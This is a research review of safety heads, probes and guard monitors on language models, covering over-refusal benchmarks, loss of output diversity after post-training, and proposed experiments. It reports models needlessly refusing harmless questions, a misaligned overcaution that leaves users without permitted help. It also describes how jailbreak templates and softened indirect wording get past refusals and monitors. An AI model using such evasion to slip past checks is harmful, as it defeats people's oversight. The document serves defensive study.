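*SSP-Bench* (2026) breaks down needless refusals by subject. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Models refused most often on the subjects closest to identity and history, as would be expected if labels were biased, but the test can't identify the cause. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with *SSP-Bench*'s own measure of needless refusal, which is a good reason not to rely on XSTest alone. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports needless refusals by small models in criminal cases, where documents often describe violence. These tests use finished models, whose refusals may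 come from any mixture of training data and preference training.

Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in groups of three that set the same task for different proteins, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Hedged answers, which a yes-or-no count of refusals leaves out, made up another 18 percentage points for the harmless proteins and 13.5 for the riskiest, where models more often refused outright.

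For Anthropic's models, 99.8% of the refusals had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to the service through which users reach the model, not to the model's weights. If they are right, the refusals come from run-time filtering. They could not see inside the service, so their attribution is an inference from the pattern of replies.

### Narrower output after preference training

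In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and data. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and compared how much the replies differed in meaning. "Think" models learn to write out their reasoning, "Instruct" models answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models are base models trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or preferred answers. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

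| Model line | Change from fine-tuning on examples | Change from preference training | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

On a creative-writing task, the Think model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though its word diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Measuring only vocabulary would have missed this loss. A judge still preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, so less diversity doesn't mean lower quality. Some of the loss is the removal of wrong answers, which accounted for about 62% of it on one programming test but only 17% on a test of following instructions.

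The loss of diversity comes from fine-tuning and preference data of all kinds. Karouzos and colleagues didn't separate out safety data, and the large difference between Think and Instruct at the first stage suggests that the breadth of the examples matters a great deal. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* describes the loss as widely attributed to safety-driven training, but the Olmo results give little support to singling out safety.

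Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the mathematics of preference training, which usually rewards preferred replies and penalises distance from the original model. At the optimum, the probability of a reply is proportional to

P_original(reply) × exp(βr),

where r is the reply's reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose a specific and a vague answer about a medicine start out equally likely, and the vague one has a reward 0.1 higher because a few annotators found it safer. At β = 10 the model gives the vague answer 73% of the time, and at β = 50 more than 99%. A slight preference for caution can become near-total avoidance without any label that marks the specific answer as harmful.

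Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such narrowing spreads to new topics. They trained three models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions but none about work or family. The models soon favoured the trained side on nearly all test questions, including those about work and family. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model also could not recognise which answer expressed the other side, and training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability.

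This makes it plausible that a safety gradient on one subject could affect others, but the training in this experiment rewarded particular answers, which a labelling loss doesn't do. The experiment also suggests a test for any model that avoids a subject. If the model discusses the subject well when explicitly asked to be specific, its default has changed but it can still discuss the subject.

Not every result points to less diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too little and too much diversity. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, versions without safety training gave more varied answers than the original in one model family and less varied answers in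 another. Attributing a drop in diversity after joint training to the safety loss would therefore require a control.

### The closest tests of a safety gradient

Three experiments described earlier come closest to testing whether shared training makes models avoid subjects, but none settles it. DIRECTOR's generic replies may come from its run-time scoring rather than shared training, and SafeKey's extra refusals on XSTest may come partly from query masking. Zhou and colleagues don't measure diversity.

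Sun and colleagues train the whole model with a safety loss, but that loss rewards safe replies rather than safety labels. After ordinary safety fine-tuning on examples, the XSTest score fell from 88.5 to 83.0 for Llama but rose from 65.5 to 87.0 for Qwen. They count XSTest among their safety tests, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer needless refusals. They also don't measure the range of topics the models cover.

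### An experiment with four versions of one model

The two-model comparison suggested earlier becomes more informative with four versions, all trained from the same starting weights:

- (a) the generation loss only;
- (b) joint training with a safety head;
- (c) the same head with a stop-gradient;
- (d) joint training on shuffled labels, which have the same share of "unsafe" but no connection to the texts.

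All four versions should train on the same generation data in the same order, with the same number of updates to the LM head. The labelled texts should contribute only to the safety loss, or version (a) would learn from different text than the others. As in the two-model comparison, the safety head is not used to generate the test replies, and the sampling settings stay the same.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
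|---|---|
| (c) against (a) | A flaw in the set-up, such as a shared cap on gradient length, because the safety gradient never reaches the trunk |
| (b) against (c) | The total effect of the safety gradient on the text |
| (d) against (c) | The effect of disturbing the trunk with meaningless labels |
| (b) against (d) | The effect of which texts carry which labels |

Suppose versions (a) and (c) refuse 5% of harmless questions about medicines, (d) refuses 6% and (b) refuses 11%. The safety gradient then adds six percentage points to the refusal rate, one from general disturbance and five from the content of the labels. Better labels or more harmless medical examples might reduce those five points. If (d) also refused 11%, changing the labels would not help, and a smaller loss weight would be the better remedy.

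The safety gradient could be much stronger in one of versions (b) and (d) than in the other. With the real labels in (b), the head's errors shrink as it learns. The errors stay large with the shuffled labels in (d), but the head's weights may stay close to zero. The developer should record the gradient's length at the trunk and adjust λ in (d) to match (b). Reshuffling the labels on every pass through the data would stop the model from memorising them.

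A fifth version could shuffle the labels only within each subject. If 80% of the medical texts were labelled unsafe before the shuffle, 80% still would be, but the labels would no longer distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. If this version avoids medicine as much as (b) does, the model has learned that the subject is dangerous, probably because of the balance of labels within it.

The experiment should start from both a base model and a chat model, because an "unsafe" label may push them towards different words. The test prompts should cover sensitive subjects such as medicines, chemistry, criminal law, historical atrocities, and minority groups and dialects, as well as ordinary ones such as cooking. XSTest is too small for this because it has only 25 safe prompts in each of its ten categories, so a single refusal changes a category's refusal rate by four percentage points.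 Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 1,050 prompts per subject in each version, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares replies to the same prompts.

Each version also needs several training runs. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed had accuracies with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points, and variation of that size could easily hide a small change in avoidance.

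### Why average perplexity is not enough

Suppose questions and answers about medicines make up 2% of the test text. Joint training raises the loss on them by 0.30 per token, a 35% rise in perplexity, and leaves the loss on the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.006, and average perplexity by 0.6%. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that joint training is harmless.

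Welbl and colleagues' models had this problem in practice. Under their strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on those most likely to be. The second group is a small part of ordinary web text, so it barely affects the average loss. Perplexity should therefore be reported separately for every subject in each of the four versions, along with its change from version (a) on the same documents.

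Even perplexity by subject can miss avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a run-time filter accepts every document with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than

−(ln ε) / n.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046. The filter could make texts on a subject up to a hundred times rarer while perplexity on those texts rose by less than 5%, because the filter acts once per document and perplexity averages the effect over every token. A jointly trained model could behave the same way if it rarely raised a subject but predicted the words well once the subject had come up. The proof covers only filtering, but Welbl and colleagues warn that similar problems apply to fine-tuning. A large rise in perplexity on one subject is good evidence of bias, but a model may still be biased if the rise is small, and checking this requires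 counting the topics in text the model generates.

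## Whether good safety labels require changing the shared state

Published results seem mixed on whether a safety head needs a trunk trained for it. In DIRECTOR and SafeKey, heads on unchanged hidden states did worse than heads whose gradient reached the trunk. ShieldHead roughly matched a dedicated guard model using unchanged states. The Anthropic study came close to matching one with probes, and matched one by retraining a single layer.

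These studies differ in many ways besides the training of the trunk. The table lists them with several others that kept the trunk fixed. Among the fixed-trunk studies, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on Mistral-7B in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) probed several families of chat models in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

| Study | Trunk | What the head reads | Head | Training data | Result |
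|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues (2022) | 0.4B | Last layer, every token | One layer | Toxic and safe text | 77.5% safe replies, 90.3% after joint training |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | 8B, 14B | Last layer, average over request and restatement | Linear | 1,915 requests | Loss roughly flat |
| Xuan and colleagues (2025) | 9B | Last layer, every token | Small network | Part of WildGuard's data | Level with WildGuard |
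| Cunningham and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3 Sonnet family | Every token, moving average | Linear | 70,000 prompts on biological weapons | Between guards costing 2% and 9% |
| *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) | 3B | Every layer, every token | Self-attention | WildGuardMix | F1 of 88.6, WildGuard 88.9 |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues (2025) | 7B | Last layer, last prompt token | One hidden layer | WildJailbreak | Caught 87% of unsafe prompts, Llama Guard 56% |
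| *Before the Last Token* (2026) | 7B, 8B | Last prompt token | Linear, narrow | Plain harmful and harmless prompts | Caught 95% of plain requests, 64–87% of disguised ones |
| Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) | Several families | A token inserted into the reply | Linear | 30,000 conversations | Over 99.5% accuracy |
| Karne (2026) | 31B | Last token of the request | Linear | 3,000 WildGuardMix prompts | Caught 67% of indirect requests the model refused, 21% of those it answered |

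The two weakest results also come from the least direct tests of labelling. DIRECTOR's figures measure replies rather than labels, and SafeKey's detached heads may not have trained long enough to learn. So part of the contradiction may come from what the studies measured.

### Size, layer and head capacity

Trunk size might explain DIRECTOR's result, since its trunk is by far the smallest, but it explains little of the variation among the larger models. On ToxicChat, the self-attention head in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* had F1 scores between 83.8 and 86.2 with trunks of 3, 20 and 30 billion weights, although all three use similar numbers of weights per token. Even when trained on WildGuardMix instead, the head on the smallest trunk did better on ToxicChat than ShieldHead, which scored 67.7 with a trunk of 27 billion weights. What the head reads, and how, seems to matter more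 than trunk size.

The choice of layer probably isn't the explanation either. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of Mistral-7B. From the 15th layer onward, roughly halfway up, the probes were nearly as accurate as at the last layer.

A larger head has mixed effects. In *Before the Last Token*, widening the head from 64 to 1,024 numbers changed detection of disguised requests from 72% to 78% in Llama, from 87% to 88% in Mistral and from 64% to 56% in OLMo. Chrabąszcz and colleagues replaced their small head with two transformer layers that read the whole prompt. Detection on WildJailbreak rose from 87% to 95%, but the share of ordinary exam questions correctly labelled safe fell from 99% to 85%, which they attribute to overfitting. The self-attention head in *A BERTology View* also reads the whole prompt, yet it improved results on unfamiliar data. This may be because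 it is much smaller than two full transformer layers and its settings were chosen after a long search.

The choice of test data can reverse the ranking of two safety classifiers, so a conclusion about frozen states drawn from one test may not hold on another. *HoloAegis* (2026) compares a frozen encoder that has no trained head with a guard model of seven billion weights. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe text scores above a random safe one. The two tied on toxicity. The frozen encoder led by 20 points on harmful behaviours and trailed by 36 points on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

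### Evidence that disappears by the last token

Where the head reads from explains more of the split. *Before the Last Token* takes harmful requests that its probes usually catch and wraps them in jailbreak templates, such as role play. The probes missed 696 of the wrapped prompts. In 279 of these, a program could locate the original request inside the template, and the same probe detected the danger there every time. In those cases, the frozen trunk had represented the danger, but the probe could not detect it from the last token's hidden state.

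Taking the highest score over all tokens doesn't solve this. It flagged every wrapped request, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. A better method compares the whole sequence of hidden states with two simple statistical models, one fitted to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. After compressing each state to 64 numbers, z, it computes

score = (1/T) [ln p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − ln p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)],

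where T is the number of tokens. This caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probes. It learned only from plain prompts, and the trunk stayed the same.

A simpler compromise is to average over each short window of tokens and take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried this on Llama-3.3-70B, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combines it with learned attention. The Gemini probe classified better than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

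*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar average when training linear probes. Suppose one harmless token gets a logit of 8 and the nine around it get −4. The highest single score is above 0.999, but the average logit is −2.8, which gives a score of 0.06. Ten consecutive tokens with a logit of 2 would still score 0.88. The training loss also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe needn't label a harmless opening "unsafe" because of what comes later. On recorded jailbreaks, the probes were competitive with small fine-tuned classifiers, and combining the two was more robust than using either alone. The unchanged states and the fine-tuned classifiers therefore seem to contain partly different information.

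### Any-Depth Alignment and the inserted header

A chat model marks the start of each reply with a short, fixed sequence of tokens called the assistant header, which includes a token naming the assistant as the writer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted this header again in the middle of a reply and read the hidden state there. In their view, this works because refusals in safety training usually come directly after the header, so the model's assessment of danger becomes concentrated at those tokens.

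The training set had 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, with another 3,000 for validation. Each reply was cut to 500 tokens and sampled every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. At each sampled point, the states of the last generated token and of a token in an inserted header were recorded. A linear probe on the header states exceeded 99.5% validation accuracy across model families and sizes. Probes on the last generated token did substantially worse at every layer. The token that names the assistant often worked best, and a line break inserted in the same place worked much worse.

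For Llama-3.1-8B, they also drew two-dimensional maps of the states at layer 15. Just after the prompt, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the replies grew longer, the header states separated into two groups, while the states of the last generated token still overlapped. A two-dimensional map discards most of the information in h, so a head might still be able to separate states that overlap on it. In *ForeSight* (2026), a classifier trained on the first generated token still worked at later positions in Llama-3.1-8B, though it got worse in Qwen3-8B.

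The validation data came from the same collections as the training data, so the 99.5% is weaker evidence than the results on other datasets. In one of those tests, Gemma-2-9B was given the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply as if it had already written them. The model itself refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. The probe stopped at least 99.7% of these replies on each of four datasets, compared with 95.6% to 99.6% for the guard model Granite Guardian. On XSTest, the probe flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, while the model alone refused 14.0%. The harmful replies came from a deliberately misaligned GPT model and averaged over 3,500 tokens, so they may be more obviously harmful than the replies that are hardest to detect.

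The probe also still stopped over 99% of replies that began with 100 harmful tokens after the chat model was trained for 1,000 more steps on ordinary instructions. False alarm rates can change separately from detection rates. If an update added the same amount to every score, the probe would rank texts as well as before but flag more harmless ones at the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a doubling or halving of the share of harmless prompts flagged as a failure. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites evidence that probes are also sensitive to length, although the header probe kept working to a depth of 2,500 tokens.

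### Reading safety at a separate position

These results suggest a design in which the safety head and the LM head read different positions. To check a reply, the program adds the header in a temporary branch, reads the hidden state there with the safety head, and discards the branch. The branch reuses the stored results for the earlier tokens. The real reply continues from the text without the header, so the LM head computes the same probabilities as it would without the check.

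Each check takes about as long as generating one more token. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 MB of extra memory per check, whatever the length of the reply. A guard that read a 10,000-token reply from the start needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB. Checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to generation time, but up to 24 harmful tokens can appear before the next check. Checking after every token would roughly double generation time, so a head that reads the ordinary hidden state is much faster for continuous scoring.

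A separate position might also reduce interference under joint training. The state at the token that names the assistant predicts only the next piece of a fixed header, so pushing it along w wouldn't directly change the logits of any word in the reply. But the safety gradient would still change weights that every token uses, so the effect could spread to ordinary text through K, the matrix that describes how texts share weights. Changes to the header's states could also affect real replies, since each reply follows a header and draws information from it. A developer who wants a guarantee against interference still needs a frozen trunk or a stop-gradient.

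Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose training a new token for safety labelling. If the developer trained only that token's input vector and the safety head, the hidden state at the token's position could adapt to labelling while the original weights stayed the same. The new token would never appear in the generator's input in ordinary use.

### Requests that the model and the monitor both miss

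Reading the hidden state at a better position can't reveal a danger that the model doesn't represent. Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of each with the same intent. In eight attempts at each version, Gemma-4-31B gave at least one answer to 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and for 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

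Karne then set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows how the monitors did on the indirect versions. Its last column shows how many of the 344 softened requests the monitor did not flag and the model answered.

| Monitor | Caught, of those the model refused | Caught, of those it answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
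| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The first three methods use the model's own hidden states. Latent Guard, for example, compares a state with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The model refused about three quarters of the indirect requests that the linear probe caught anyway, so a safety head with a good average score may add much less protection than that score suggests.

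The model's states suggest a likely reason. Karne measured how far each request lay along a "harmfulness" direction, in standard deviations of ordinary prompts. Requests the model answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5, while those it refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9. Softer wording lowers this value, so the model answers the request and a head on the same states fails to flag it. The head may also learn to detect when the model is about to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the state at a reasoning model's first thinking token predicts whether it will refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95.

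Guards with their own trained trunks had the same weakness, though WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had it to a lesser degree, so this evidence doesn't clearly favor training the trunk. Training data made a large difference. Qwen3Guard caught 24% of a held-out set of indirect harmful requests that the model answered. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on harmful requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and fine-tuning on all three versions of the requests raised it to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in three versions to the training data cut these false alarms to 1.1% and left detection at 89%.

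The fine-tuned guard also flagged 9% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%. Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data barely reduced this rate and eliminated the improvement on unfamiliar tests. Karne didn't retrain any of the monitors that read the model's states. A probe trained on the same rewritten requests might close much of the gap with the trunk frozen. If it couldn't, that would be good evidence that the labels need new features.

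### Recognising a danger without acting on it

In other cases the model represents the danger but answers anyway. Chrabąszcz and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to classify the unsafe prompts in WildJailbreak, and it labelled 84% of them correctly, but about half of its replies on that test set were unsafe. If both figures cover the same prompts, the model gave unsafe replies to at least about 34% of the prompts despite labelling them correctly (84 + 50 − 100). A small head on the last prompt token detected 87% of the unsafe prompts, and putting the classification instruction before the prompt raised this only to 88%.

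Zhang, Estornell and colleagues saw a similar gap in a DeepSeek model. After they inserted the header, the model often failed to refuse, but a linear probe on the header states still detected nearly all the harmful replies.

For the WildJailbreak prompts, a head that reads the generator's representation is useful because it can use information that the generator does not act on, without any safety gradient in the trunk. The head is much less useful for Karne's softened requests, where the representation itself changes with the wording. Joint training could help in both cases. It would have to strengthen the link between recognition and behaviour for the WildJailbreak prompts, as SafeKey's heads seem to do, and improve recognition for the softened requests. However, training the hidden state to reduce a safety head's loss may make it a less independent sign of what the model will do.

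### How many weights labelling needs to change

Alderete and colleagues provide some evidence on how much training the trunk needs. They trained some safety classifiers by updating all 400 million weights and others by training LoRA adapters with 8.1 million weights. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe prompts labelled correctly and the share of unsafe prompts labelled correctly.

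When the models trained on labels alone at conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA, but LoRA's rate was too high. The researchers then searched for a good rate in the same way for both methods, running each version 15 times. An encoder (a model that reads the whole prompt in both directions) scored 84.4% with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning, a difference within the two-point margin they had set in advance.

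The training target mattered more. A left-to-right model with LoRA gained 4.0 points, reaching 82.7%, when it learned to write a short reason after its verdict. Full fine-tuning on the same target reached 82.6%. Training the LoRA model to write a meaningless sentence of the same length instead didn't help. On WildJailbreak, which was not in the training data, adding the reason raised the LoRA model's accuracy from 55.7% to 69.0%. These results fit the earlier evidence that a generation loss can improve labels.

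Labelling familiar kinds of prompts therefore doesn't seem to require retraining every weight. But training few weights can still change the hidden state h substantially for any text, because these adapters act in every layer. LoRA may also not match full fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts, since at the conventional rates the fully fine-tuned encoder scored 69.6% on WildJailbreak and the LoRA version scored 63.8%.

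The experiment did not test a trained head on a frozen trunk, so it can't establish whether good safety labels require changing the trunk. Even if they do, text generation can stay unchanged, because a separate labelling path like LoRA-Guard's uses the adapters only for labelling. Comparing a well-designed head on frozen states with the same head plus adapters would settle the question, provided both are trained on the same prompts and tested on disguised and softly worded requests.
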